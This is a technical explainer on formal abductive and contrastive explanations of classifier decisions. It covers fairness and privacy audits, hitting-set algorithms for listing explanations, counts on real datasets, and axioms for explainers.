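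A decision passes their separate test for fairness if at least one of its explanations has a counterpart in the other group that leads to the same decision. The counterpart is meant to describe people of equal merit. For Yahya, it covers women of the same age group, with the same savings and loan duration, who are not single. They are also rated good risks, so Sonna and Grastien call his decision fair as well as biased. Other definitions could lead to different conclusions. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed the existing definitions and concluded that there is no single clear one.

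Even all the explanations of a decision about a person may not be enough for a privacy audit. In *Beyond Verification*, Sonna, Grastien and Benn (2025) ask whether an observer could work out a sensitive fact about a person from the decision and part of that person's data. In their example, a university pays tutors a supplement if they are sick, or if they are PhD students who have experience or work extra hours. Observers can see who is a PhD student and who has experience, but not who is sick or works extra hours.

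- Tata has experience but is not a PhD student, and receives the supplement. An observer who knows the rule can conclude that Tata is sick, so the decision leaks the illness.
- Tete is a sick PhD student with no experience and no extra hours. The only minimal explanation of Tete's supplement is the illness, but the decision does not leak it. To an observer, Tete could just as well be a healthy PhD student who works extra hours.

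An explanation of somebody else's decision, {PhD student, Extra hours}, protects Tete. Its visible part fits Tete, and it doesn't mention illness. Sonna, Grastien and Benn prove that a decision leaks nothing if and only if at least one explanation of this kind exists, whether it belongs to the person or to someone else. If a decision leaks, all of the person's own explanations contain the sensitive fact, but Tete's case shows that this can also happen when nothing leaks. So the auditor needs one suitable explanation, but may have to look beyond the person's own. They applied the method to three classifiers trained on the German credit data and found a leak in one. Each audit took less than ten seconds.

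### Is one explanation enough for the person concerned?

A loan applicant who only wants to know whether the decision has a sound basis may need only the explanation {Bank}. The fact it contains about the applicant guarantees the loan, and other grounds would not make that guarantee any stronger. The number of alternative explanations does not matter for this purpose, although Capdevielle and Cifuentes suggest that any individual explanation "might not be useful" because a decision can have exponentially many.

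Having only one explanation matters more when the classifier refuses someone, because that person may want to contest the decision or try again. For example, an applicant who is 19, wants a car, and has a credit score of 600 and 1,000 in the bank is refused. The refusal has two minimal explanations, {Purpose, Credit, Bank} and {Age, Credit, Bank}. If the lender gives only {Purpose, Credit, Bank}, that explanation fully justifies the refusal and even proves that it is unbiased with respect to age.

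The applicant can't quickly raise the score or the balance, but decides to go to college and applies again for an education loan. The lender applies the same rule and refuses again. Now the only minimal explanation is {Age, Credit, Bank}, and the decision is biased, because a 30-year-old with the same purpose, score and balance would get the loan. The explanation that the lender left out the first time would have warned the applicant that age was already an obstacle. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that a malicious explainer can discourage people from contesting a decision by choosing which explanation to give, and the lender in this example could do so without stating anything false.

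European law also appears to call for more than a sound basis. In 2025, the CJEU, the European Union's highest court, ruled on what a customer should learn about automated credit scoring by the company Dun & Bradstreet. The IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, reports that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, it may also be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result.

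{Purpose, Credit, Bank} alone would probably not satisfy the ruling, although the ruling was not about minimal explanations. This explanation omits age, which the rule also uses, and does not show that changing the purpose of the loan would make no difference. The lender could supply both facts by naming all the features the rule uses and describing which changes would have led to approval, without listing every minimal explanation.

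## How are all the minimal explanations found, and how many are there?

Rerunning the deletion algorithm with the features in a different order can find more explanations. Every minimal explanation comes up under some order, but most runs repeat one already found. For the loan applicant, most orders lead to {Credit} or {Bank}, and even after all three explanations have been found, the results don't show that there is no fourth. With 20 features there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders to try.

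Better methods search for minimal and contrastive explanations together, because either list, once complete, determines the other.

### Hitting sets

A set of features hits a collection of sets if it shares at least one feature with each of them. It is a minimal hitting set if it no longer does so after losing any one of its features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that the two kinds of explanation are related as follows:

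- The minimal explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations.
- The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal explanations.

This derives from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which uses hitting sets to work out which faulty parts could account for a system's malfunction.

The first statement also has a short direct proof, which uses the earlier result that changing a group of features can alter the decision exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient.

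1. Suppose a set S has no feature in common with some contrastive explanation C. Changing the features in C can alter the decision while everything in S stays the same, so S is not sufficient.
2. Suppose S is not sufficient. Then changing the features outside S can alter the decision. Those features therefore include a whole contrastive explanation, and S has nothing in common with it.

So a set is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, and the minimal explanations are the minimal hitting sets. The second statement follows in the same way, with the two kinds of explanation swapped.

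The loan applicant has two contrastive explanations, {Credit, Bank, Age} and {Credit, Bank, Purpose}. Credit and Bank are each in both, so {Credit} and {Bank} are hitting sets. A hitting set that contains neither must contain both Age and Purpose, so the smallest is {Age, Purpose}. These three are the applicant's only minimal explanations, because every other hitting set contains one of them. Conversely, any set that hits all three must contain Credit, Bank and either Age or Purpose, so the minimal ones are the two contrastive explanations.

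The list of contrastive explanations also shows which features are necessary and which are relevant. If changing one feature alone can alter the decision, that feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, so every abductive explanation must include it. As Ignatiev and colleagues point out, the necessary features are therefore exactly those that form a contrastive explanation on their own. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one contrastive explanation.

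*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) applies the result beyond tables of data to finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One automaton in the paper rejects the word "accc". It would accept the word if the first letter were "b", or if the second and fourth letters changed to make "abcd". The contrastive explanations, written as positions in the word, are {1} and {2, 4}, so the minimal explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The first letter is necessary for the rejection, along with either the second or the fourth.

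The one restriction is that the contrastive explanations have to allow a change to any other class. Suppose a lender's software can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to staff. The hitting sets of the changes that lead to refusal guarantee only that the software will not refuse the application, so it might still refer it to staff.

Hitting sets can also be used to find a smallest explanation, which is a hitting set with the fewest features. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding such a set is NP-hard, but that modern solvers can do it in practice, often faster than they can search for a smallest explanation directly.

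### An algorithm that lists both kinds

A program could first find all the contrastive explanations and then compute their hitting sets, but it might run for a long time before it produced a single minimal explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues instead adapt MARCO, an algorithm from 2016 for finding the causes of contradictions in logical formulas. Their version finds both kinds of explanation as it goes. Each round has these steps:

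1. **Propose.** Choose a minimal set S that hits every contrastive explanation found so far and does not contain any minimal explanation found so far. If there is no such set, stop.
2. **Test.** Check whether S is sufficient.
3. **If it is sufficient,** report S as a minimal explanation. From now on, block every set that contains it.
4. **If it is not,** grow S by adding features one at a time, keeping each one only if the set is still not sufficient. Report the features left outside as a contrastive explanation. From now on, block every set that does not hit it.

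A sufficient set needs no trimming in step 3, because any smaller set would fail to hit some known contrastive explanation and so could not be sufficient. Other versions of the algorithm may propose sets with unnecessary features, and use the deletion algorithm to shrink those that turn out to be sufficient.

In step 4, the grown set is not sufficient, so changing the features outside it can alter the decision. Adding any one of those features to the set would make it sufficient, so all of them are needed for the change, and together they form a contrastive explanation.

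After reporting {Credit}, the program has to block every set that contains {Credit}, not just {Credit} itself, so that the next explanation is also minimal. Liberatore and Schaerf (2018), in *On the Complexity of Second-Best Abductive Explanations*, distinguish two ways to ask for another explanation. One is to remove the known explanations from the list of all sufficient sets and take a minimal set from what remains. After {Credit}, this could produce {Credit, Age}, because the only smaller sufficient set inside {Credit, Age} has been removed. The other, which the program uses, is to ask for a different set that was minimal from the start.

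In the following run on the loan decision, the algorithm tries the features in the order Age, Purpose, Credit, Bank when it grows a set.

| Round | Proposed set | Sufficient? | What the program reports | What later proposals must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | No; grows to {Age} | Contrastive: {Purpose, Credit, Bank} | Include Purpose, Credit or Bank |
| 2 | {Purpose} | No; cannot grow | Contrastive: {Age, Credit, Bank} | Include Age, Credit or Bank |
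| 3 | {Credit} | Yes | Minimal: {Credit} | Leave out Credit |
| 4 | {Bank} | Yes | Minimal: {Bank} | Leave out Bank |
| 5 | {Age, Purpose} | Yes | Minimal: {Age, Purpose} | Leave out Age or Purpose |
| 6 | None possible | | Stop | |

In the sixth round, a proposal without Credit and Bank would need Purpose to satisfy the condition from round 1 and Age to satisfy the one from round 2. Round 5 ruled out that combination, so the search ends.

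The program can't stop before it has found every minimal explanation. A minimal explanation not yet found hits every contrastive explanation and contains no other minimal explanation, so none of the conditions rules it out. A similar argument shows that the program also finds every contrastive explanation.

This run took 12 sufficiency checks, only four fewer than testing all 16 subsets. The difference grows with more features, because each new feature doubles the number of subsets, while the number of rounds depends only on how many explanations there are. Every round except the last finds a new explanation.

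### Finding one, another and all

The difficulty of finding one minimal explanation depends mainly on the sufficiency check. This check is quick for a decision tree, so the deletion algorithm is quick too. Biradar and colleagues note that fast algorithms also exist for naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh the evidence from each feature separately, and for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class.

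For ensembles of trees and for neural networks, each check can itself be a hard problem, which the program passes to a logic solver or a similar tool, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes. The deletion algorithm needs one check per feature. Ignatiev and colleagues report that a contrastive explanation needs fewer checks, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

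Once a program has one minimal explanation, it can find a second with little extra effort. Suppose it has found {Age, Purpose}. Any other minimal explanation must leave out Age or Purpose, because otherwise it would contain {Age, Purpose} and would not be minimal. The program therefore removes Age from the full set of features and checks whether the rest is sufficient. {Purpose, Credit, Bank} is sufficient, so the deletion algorithm will find {Credit} or {Bank} inside it. If the check had failed, the program would have put Age back and removed Purpose instead. If both checks had failed, {Age, Purpose} would have been the only minimal explanation.

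A lender that shows an applicant one explanation could therefore also say whether there are others, without listing them. This takes at most one extra check for each feature in the explanation.

Finding another explanation takes more work as the list grows, because each new explanation has to leave out at least one feature from every explanation already found. After ten explanations with five features each, there can be 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations of features to leave out. Hitting-set algorithms search these combinations far more efficiently than trying each in turn, but nobody knows how to make the search efficient in every case.

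Finding all the explanations is easier for some classifiers. In 2020, Marques-Silva and colleagues published a method that lists them for naive Bayes and other linear classifiers with polynomial delay. This means the time to find the next explanation is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, however many have already been found.

No such method is known for decision trees, although they look simpler than most classifiers. Since the list of explanations may be very long, a fair standard is a running time polynomial in the combined size of the tree and the list. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* shows that an algorithm that met this standard for trees could also list the minimal hitting sets of any collection of sets equally efficiently. Whether that is possible is a long-standing open question. The result therefore explains why nobody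 has found an efficient method for trees, but doesn't prove that none exists.

The same paper gives an algorithm that does meet the standard for a different task, listing all the prime implicants of a tree. The minimal explanations of a decision are just the prime implicants that fit the instance, but listing only those is harder by this standard, which allows less time for a shorter list. A program that searches through all the prime implicants for the few that fit could spend nearly all its time on those that don't.

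### Few contrastive explanations, many minimal ones

All of a decision tree's contrastive explanations can be listed in polynomial time. Audemard and colleagues look at each leaf that gives a different class from the instance's and note the features on its path whose values differ from the instance's. Changing those features sends the input to that leaf. Any change that alters the decision must end at one of these leaves, so every contrastive explanation is among the sets noted. The last step is to discard any set that contains another. A tree never has more contrastive explanations than leaves.

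One example is a tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four yes-or-no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth, in which each new shoot grows from the side of an older one. The tree classifies a plant with all four features as a Cattleya. Seven of the tree's leaves give the opposite answer, and each produces a set of features. Three of these sets remain at the end: {Sympodial}, {Fragrant, Leaves} and {Fragrant, Large}. The plant's two minimal explanations are the minimal hitting sets of these three: {Fragrant, Sympodial} and {Leaves, Large, Sympodial}.

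Two is a manageable number, but a minimal explanation needs a feature from every contrastive explanation, and the choices can multiply. Consider a tree that asks an applicant up to 20 main questions in a row:

- After a "yes", it goes on to the next main question.
- After a "no", it asks a backup question, and the answer to that decides the application.
- After 20 "yes" answers, it asks one final question, which decides the application.

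An applicant for whom all 41 answers would be "yes" is successful. There are only 21 contrastive explanations: the final question alone, and each main question together with its backup. A minimal explanation contains the final question and one question from each of the 20 main-backup pairs, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal explanations. They all have 21 features, so showing only the smallest would not shorten the list.

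Audemard and colleagues prove that the numbers of minimal and of smallest explanations can both grow exponentially with the number of features. Even in a shallow tree, with n features and a depth of log₂(n + 1), a decision can have at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2) minimal explanations. For example, a tree with 127 features and a depth of seven tests at most seven features for any one input, but a decision can have at least 186 billion minimal explanations. No algorithm can list them all in polynomial time, because writing them down would take too long.

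Smallest contrastive explanations can also be hard to find. Bassan and colleagues report that finding one takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is NP-hard for a neural network.

### Counts on real data

Exponential growth in specially built trees doesn't show what happens in ordinary ones. In 2021, Audemard and colleagues trained ten trees on each of 90 public datasets and counted the minimal explanations for up to 100 randomly chosen decisions per tree. They did this without listing the explanations, by translating the problem into a logical circuit from which a program can calculate the total. For 87 of the datasets, the median time was no more than a second.

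The table shows six of the datasets. The columns for explanations give the median and the maximum number per decision.

| Dataset | Yes-or-no features in a tree, on average | Minimal | Contrastive | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 46 | 16; 444 | 13; 33 | 2; 21 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 148 | 10,387; 9.7 million | 54; 145 | 2; 144 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 265 | 15,712; 2.5 billion | 50; 107 | 4; 384 |
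| MNIST, 3 or 8 (handwritten digits) | 251 | 14.8 million; 1.7 × 10¹³ | 62; 107 | 32; 3,072 |
| Lending (loans) | 1,131 | 4.6 × 10¹⁴; 9.4 × 10³⁰ | 157; 311 | 3; 192 |
| Adult (income) | 2,975 | not reported; above 10²⁵ | 201; 470 | 3; 256 |

The figure for Adult is a lower limit because the count timed out on 203 of the 1,000 decisions. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal explanations, which would take more than 15,000 years to read at one per second.

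A person could read the 16 minimal explanations of a typical Compas decision, but not the 10,387 of a typical Recidivism decision. There are far fewer contrastive explanations, and by duality they contain the same information, so a few dozen or a few hundred of them can represent trillions of minimal explanations. A decision usually has even fewer smallest explanations, often two or three. But on three datasets, including one of handwritten 4s and 9s, some decisions had more than 10,000.

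Decisions can have many minimal explanations because most relevant features are not necessary. A typical decision on the Adult data had 263 relevant features, of which only seven were necessary. The others can replace one another in various combinations.

Two choices in the experiment probably made the counts larger. The researchers set no limit on tree depth, and the trees for Recidivism and Adult averaged around 13,000 nodes, far more than anyone would read. They also counted every yes-or-no test as a separate feature. If a tree tests in one place whether a person is over 30 and in another whether the person is over 40, these are two features, and two minimal explanations may differ only in which age limit they contain.

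### Why the choice of features matters

A decision based on m features can have at most "m choose m/2" minimal explanations, with m/2 rounded down. This limit follows from Sperner's theorem, which applies because no minimal explanation contains another. It is 6 for four features, 252 for ten, and about 10²⁹ for a hundred, so describing the input with fewer, broader features lowers it greatly.

Experiments on ensembles of trees suggest that this matters in practice. In their 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal explanation for every instance in six datasets. Their classifiers were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small trees, in this case 50 per class with a depth of three. Four of the datasets have the following averages per decision:

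| Dataset | Minimal explanations | Contrastive explanations | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 |

On Recidivism, the average was 16 for the ensembles, compared with a median of more than 10,000 for the single trees. The difference probably has a lot to do with the features, since an ensemble is normally considered harder to explain than a single tree. Ignatiev and colleagues treated an attribute as one feature, however many times the trees tested it, and for Spambase they kept only ten words per email. The models were also different, and much smaller than the largest single trees, so the features may not account for the whole gap. In these ensembles, unlike the single trees, contrastive explanations slightly outnumbered minimal ones, so a short list of contrastive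 explanations can't be counted on outside decision trees.

More recent results for random forests, in which many trees vote on the class, are less encouraging. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, tested two programs on 20 datasets, with trees of depth six and a limit of 100 seconds. For single trees, they could list all the minimal and all the contrastive explanations in every case. For random forests, an existing tool called PyXAI listed all the contrastive explanations in 42.6% of cases, and their own program did so in 6.4%. A method that starts by listing all the contrastive explanations would therefore not finish that step within the time limit for most of these forests.

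Listing all minimal explanations is even harder for large neural networks, where even one optimal explanation is too hard to compute. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that computing an optimal explanation is possible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, the simple units that many networks consist of. This limit applies even to a weaker kind of explanation, which has to hold only for limited changes to the input. For larger networks, existing methods can find explanations that are sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

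### Concepts instead of pixels

For image classifiers, one response is to use named concepts instead of pixels as features. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use between 150 and 300 concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest". They use CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to locate each concept in the classifier's internal representation of an image. They can then erase a concept from the representation and see whether the prediction changes.

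In this setting, a minimal explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which of the other concepts are erased. One classifier recognized some images of ships from {Harbour} alone, and some images of deer from {Forest} alone. These explanations are easy to read and show that the classifier can rely on the background, which a scattered set of pixels might not make clear.

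Checking whether a set of concepts is sufficient would normally mean trying every combination of the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. Under this assumption, they can check a set by erasing all the other concepts and running the last part of the classifier once. They report experimental support for the assumption, but where it fails, a set that passes the check may not be sufficient.

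They compare three ways of listing explanations:

- The first tries every set of up to two concepts.
- The second is Ignatiev and colleagues' hitting-set algorithm, which they stop after 250 rounds.
- The third collects the explanations that the second has found for a group of similar images, and checks whether each one also works for the other images in the group.

Using the researchers' own way of erasing concepts, these methods found on average 167, 63 and 714 minimal explanations per image for cat images that one network classified correctly. For satellite images of lakes that another network mistook for pasture, the averages were 4, 195 and 10,234. The third method does well because similar images often share explanations, and checking a known explanation on a new image takes little computation.

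The hitting-set algorithm did worse with a slower method of erasing concepts. It found contrastive explanations but ran out of time before it found any minimal abductive ones. This can happen because, as in the loan example, the algorithm starts with very small proposals. These are rarely sufficient, so its first results tend to be contrastive.

The coarser vocabulary makes it feasible to find hundreds or thousands of minimal explanations for a large image classifier, but usually not all of them, because 300 concepts still have 2³⁰⁰ subsets. The explanations also guarantee less than those for the loan applicant, because they only cover erasing concepts from one image's representation, not every image that contains a harbour.

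## Can an explainer be both concise and complete?

Even if a program could list every minimal explanation of a decision, an explainer may not need to return them all. One way to decide what it should return is to write down desirable properties, called axioms, and prove which explainers satisfy them. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) do this with ten axioms in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, and prove that no explainer can satisfy both an axiom against unnecessary features and an axiom against omissions.

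An explainer can be concise and still give every minimal explanation. The axiom against omissions conflicts with conciseness only because it also requires sets with unneeded features, such as {Credit, Age} for the loan applicant.

### The axioms

Amgoud and colleagues' explainers use a sample D of classified inputs, which can be any part or all of the feature space F but must include the instance v being explained. An explanation E is a set of feature values, such as "Age = 30", and an input is a set with one value for every feature, so E ⊆ y means that the input y fits the explanation E. L(v) is the set of explanations that the explainer L returns for v.

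Most of the axioms concern counterexamples, which are inputs that fit a set of values but belong to a different class from the instance:

Cex(E, D):  ∃y ∈ D: E ⊆ y ∧ κ(y) ≠ κ(v)

A set of the instance's values is sufficient on the sample if it has no counterexample there.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Every explanation consists of the instance's own values | If E ∈ L(v), then E ⊆ v |
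| Validity | No explanation has a counterexample in the sample | If E ∈ L(v), then ¬Cex(E, D) |
| Success | There is at least one explanation | L(v) ≠ ∅ |
| Irreducibility | Removing any one value from an explanation leaves a set with a counterexample in the sample | If E ∈ L(v) and l ∈ E, then Cex(E∖{l}, D) |
| Completeness | Every set of the instance's values that the explainer leaves out has a counterexample in the sample | If E ⊆ v and E ∉ L(v), then Cex(E, D) |

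An explainer satisfies an axiom only if the condition holds for every classifier, sample and instance.

Some of these axioms rule out little on their own. For the loan applicant, {Age} satisfies Irreducibility because removing Age leaves the empty set, which doesn't guarantee approval since the rule refuses some applicants. Only Validity excludes {Age}. An explainer that never returns anything satisfies Feasibility, Validity and Irreducibility, so Success is needed to exclude it. An explainer that returned all 16 subsets of the applicant's features would satisfy Completeness, although three of them don't guarantee approval.

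Irreducibility and Completeness also have "strong" forms, which replace the sample D with the whole feature space F as the source of counterexamples. Despite their name, the strong forms are easier to satisfy, because F contains every counterexample in D and may contain others.

Suppose the sample contains no refused 30-year-olds, although the rule does refuse some. Then {Age} has no counterexample in the sample, so Completeness requires the explainer to return it, but Strong Completeness does not. Irreducibility rules out {Age, Purpose} because Purpose looks unnecessary on this sample, but Strong Irreducibility allows that set. If the sample is the whole feature space, the ordinary and strong forms are the same.

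The other three axioms concern clashes between explanations for different classes and the effect of enlarging the sample.

### Which explainers satisfy them

The results center on two explainers, one that returns every sufficient set and one that returns every minimal explanation. If the sample is the whole feature space, the first returns 13 sets for the loan applicant and the second returns three.

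Let 𝒮(v) be all the sufficient sets for v and 𝓜(v) all the minimal explanations, both judged on the sample. Amgoud and colleagues prove three characterisations:

- L satisfies Feasibility and Validity ⟺ L(v) ⊆ 𝒮(v) in every case.
- L satisfies Feasibility, Validity and Completeness ⟺ L(v) = 𝒮(v) in every case.
- L satisfies Feasibility, Validity and Irreducibility ⟺ L(v) ⊆ 𝓜(v) in every case.

The characterisation with only Feasibility and Validity follows directly from the definition of a sufficient set. With Completeness added, the explainer can't leave out any sufficient set, so it must return exactly 𝒮(v).

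If L returns only sufficient sets, it satisfies Irreducibility exactly when all of those sets are minimal. Suppose L satisfies Irreducibility but returns a sufficient set E that is not minimal. Then E contains a smaller sufficient set E′, and some value l is in E but not in E′. By Irreducibility, some input in the sample fits E∖{l} and has a different class. Since E′ is a subset of E∖{l}, that input also fits E′, so E′ is not sufficient, a contradiction. Conversely, removing any value from a minimal explanation leaves a set with a counterexample, so any selection of minimal explanations satisfies Irreducibility.

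Completeness therefore leaves only one possible explainer, while Irreducibility leaves a large family of them. The difference is easy to count for the loan applicant, again with the whole feature space as the sample:

| Axioms | Possible outputs for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Feasibility and Validity | 8,192 (any selection from the 13 sufficient sets) |
| The same, with Irreducibility | 8 (any selection from the three minimal explanations) |
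| The same, with Irreducibility and Success | 7 (as above, but not the empty selection) |
| The same, with Completeness | 1 (all 13 sufficient sets) |

### Why the two axioms conflict

Amgoud and colleagues prove the conflict for the strong forms, with a classifier that has two features and three classes:

| f₁ | f₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

The instance is (0, 1), which is in class 0. Suppose an explainer satisfies both Strong Irreducibility and Strong Completeness.

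1. The set {f₂ = 1} has no counterexample, because both inputs that fit it are in class 0. The set {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1} has none either, because only the instance fits it.
2. By Strong Completeness, the explainer must return both sets.
3. By Strong Irreducibility, it can't return {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1}, because removing f₁ = 0 leaves {f₂ = 1}, which has no counterexample.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no such explainer exists. Since the strong forms are easier to satisfy, the ordinary forms conflict as well.

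The axioms of completeness and irreducibility conflict for most decisions, though a single example would be enough to prove them incompatible. Completeness always requires the explainer to return the whole instance as one of its explanations, because no other input matches it. Irreducibility allows this only if every value in the instance is needed to guarantee the decision. The two axioms therefore conflict whenever a value can be removed and the rest still guarantee the decision.

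An explainer can be both concise and complete only when a change to any single feature could alter the decision. For example, suppose a classifier assigns class 0 if two binary features are equal and class 1 if they differ. The only sufficient set for each decision is the whole instance, so an explainer that returns it is both irreducible and complete.

When inputs have a fixed list of features, Completeness also implies Success, because the whole instance always qualifies as an explanation. The implication can fail for other inputs. Weinbauer and colleagues found that 14% of the molecules in the MUTAG dataset are part of another molecule with a different label. If the classifier matches the labels, these molecules, like the text "great", have no sufficient explanation, so an explainer could return nothing for them and still be complete.

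### What the conflict shows

In the two-feature example, an explainer that returns only {f₂ = 1} fails Completeness because it leaves out {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 1}. This omission loses no information, because the larger set's guarantee follows from the smaller set's.

Amgoud and colleagues use a small example to show that returning every minimal explanation violates Strong Completeness. Their classifier has two binary features and assigns the value of f₁ as the class. For the instance (0, 0), the explainer returns {f₁ = 0} and leaves out {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0}. The reader can again work out every sufficient set from this short answer, but the explainer fails the axiom.

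Failing Completeness therefore says little about how much an explainer hides. Consider two explainers for the loan applicant:

- One returns {Credit}, {Bank} and {Age, Purpose}.
- The other returns only {Bank}.

Giving the full list and giving only {Bank} both fail Completeness and satisfy Irreducibility. But the full list lets the reader work out all 13 sufficient sets and see that age can matter to the classifier, while {Bank} alone allows neither.

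The other axioms also do not separate an explainer that returns a single explanation from one that lists alternatives. Suppose both check their sets on the whole feature space, whatever sample they receive, and the first always tests the features in the same order. It follows from the definitions that they satisfy the same axioms out of the ten. If both use only the sample, the theorems again give the same result for both. An explainer could therefore stop listing alternatives without failing any axiom it satisfied before.

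"Concise" also has a narrow meaning here. Amgoud and colleagues call minimal explanations judged on a sample "concise abductive explanations", but Irreducibility applies to each explanation separately. It doesn't limit how many explanations an explainer returns, so an explainer that listed all 482 billion minimal explanations of the handwritten digit would satisfy it. It also doesn't limit the length of an explanation, which may have to include every feature.

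### A completeness condition without the padding

A weaker condition would require only that the explainer leave out no minimal explanation:

𝓜(v) ⊆ L(v)

Written like the original axiom, it becomes:

If E ⊆ v and E ∉ L(v), then Cex(E, D) or, for some l ∈ E, ¬Cex(E∖{l}, D)

The explainer may leave out a set only if the set has a counterexample or contains a value it doesn't need. Under the original axiom, only a counterexample justifies leaving a set out.

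Amgoud and colleagues do not consider this condition, but its effect follows from their theorems. Feasibility, Validity and Irreducibility together imply that L(v) ⊆ 𝓜(v). The weaker condition adds that 𝓜(v) ⊆ L(v). An explainer therefore satisfies all four exactly when L(v) = 𝓜(v), meaning it returns every minimal explanation and nothing else. This explainer exists, so the conditions no longer conflict. It also satisfies Success, because every instance with a fixed list of features has at least one minimal explanation.

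For the loan applicant, Feasibility, Validity and the weaker condition together allow 1,024 outputs, each containing the three minimal explanations and any selection of the ten padded sets, from none to all. Adding Irreducibility leaves one output, which contains only the three minimal explanations.

For an explainer that satisfies Feasibility and Validity, the condition is equivalent to requiring that every sufficient set contain at least one of the returned explanations. If the explainer returns every minimal explanation, this holds because each sufficient set contains a minimal one. If it omits a minimal explanation M, the requirement fails for M, which is sufficient but contains no other sufficient set. For example, an explainer that returns only {Bank} fails because {Credit} is sufficient and does not contain Bank.

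The weaker condition can make the output much shorter. Suppose a classifier takes 20 features, and a set of feature values guarantees its decision exactly when the set contains one particular value. That value alone is the only minimal explanation, but the original axiom requires the explainer to return all 2¹⁹, or 524,288, sufficient sets.

The number of minimal explanations remains a problem, because the weaker condition requires the explainer to return every one, even if there are millions.

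An axiom that allows at most k explanations per decision would therefore create a new conflict with completeness. Suppose a classifier has k + 1 yes-or-no features and outputs "yes" if at least one of them is "yes". When all of them are "yes", each feature alone is a minimal explanation, so there are k + 1 minimal explanations and the explainer must omit at least one. This happens for every k, however the axioms treat padding.

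### Do other axioms rule out such omissions?

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, study explainers that explain a whole class by listing combinations of values that lead to that class for any input. They also have an axiom called Completeness, but theirs requires every value shared by all members of the class to appear in at least one explanation. Their Exhaustivity axiom requires the same of every value that can make a difference to the class. Both axioms concern single values, so an explainer can satisfy them and still leave out a whole explanation if all the values in that explanation appear in others.

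They do state a theorem that would rule out omissions. According to it, the only explainer that satisfies the following four axioms is the one that returns every minimal explanation of a class:

- Irreducibility: no explanation contains an unnecessary value.
- Feasibility: every explanation fits at least one member of the class.
- Representativity: every member of the class fits at least one explanation.
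- Coherence: explanations for different classes never fit the same input.

The theorem is wrong as stated, and a classifier from Darwiche and Hirth's discussion of bias is a counterexample. The classifier outputs "yes" if X and Z are both "yes", or if Y is "yes" and Z is "no". The class "yes" has three minimal explanations: {X = yes, Z = yes}, {Y = yes, Z = no} and {X = yes, Y = yes}.

Suppose an explainer leaves out {X = yes, Y = yes} and otherwise returns every minimal explanation for this and every other classifier. It still satisfies all four axioms, even though this same omission could make an unbiased decision look biased. The two remaining explanations have no unnecessary values, and every input in the class fits one of them. Since all the explanations are still sufficient, explanations for different classes can't fit the same input. The explainer also satisfies Exhaustivity, because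 X = yes and Y = yes both appear in the remaining two.

*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) proposes seven properties for explainers of individual decisions. One of them, Success, requires an explainer to return at least one explanation, but none requires it to return every minimal explanation. Another, Non-Equivalence, can even require it to omit some, because it forbids returning two explanations that apply to exactly the same possible inputs.

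The most recent of these studies, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026), gives nine axioms, none of which is a form of completeness or irreducibility. Most of its characterisations resemble the one for Irreducibility, in that an explainer satisfies certain axioms exactly when it returns some selection from a family of explanations.

One example is a classifier that suggests an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a mild day, with a friend who likes climbing, it suggests the mountains. Seven changes to the input would change the suggestion, and four of them alter only a single feature. An explainer that gives only one of these changes, a hot day, satisfies the same two axioms as one that lists all seven. The axioms require only that the values given differ from those in the instance and that putting them into the instance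 changes the outcome.

Amgoud and Cooper treat minimality and diversity as ways to select from such a family, and leave characterising the explainers with these properties to future work. They also prove that an explainer satisfies these two axioms and Success exactly when some ranking puts the counterfactuals it returns at the top. The ranking only has to place every change that works above everything that doesn't. A provider who hides some counterfactuals can therefore always construct a ranking afterwards that justifies the choice.

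## What goes wrong when minimality is judged on a sample?

An explainer that can consult only a sample of classified inputs may drop a feature needed to guarantee the decision, because no input in the sample is a counterexample. The resulting explanation is minimal on the sample but false. The true explanation may then appear to contain unnecessary features, so even a complete list of the explanations that are minimal on the sample can omit it.

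### Why explainers use samples

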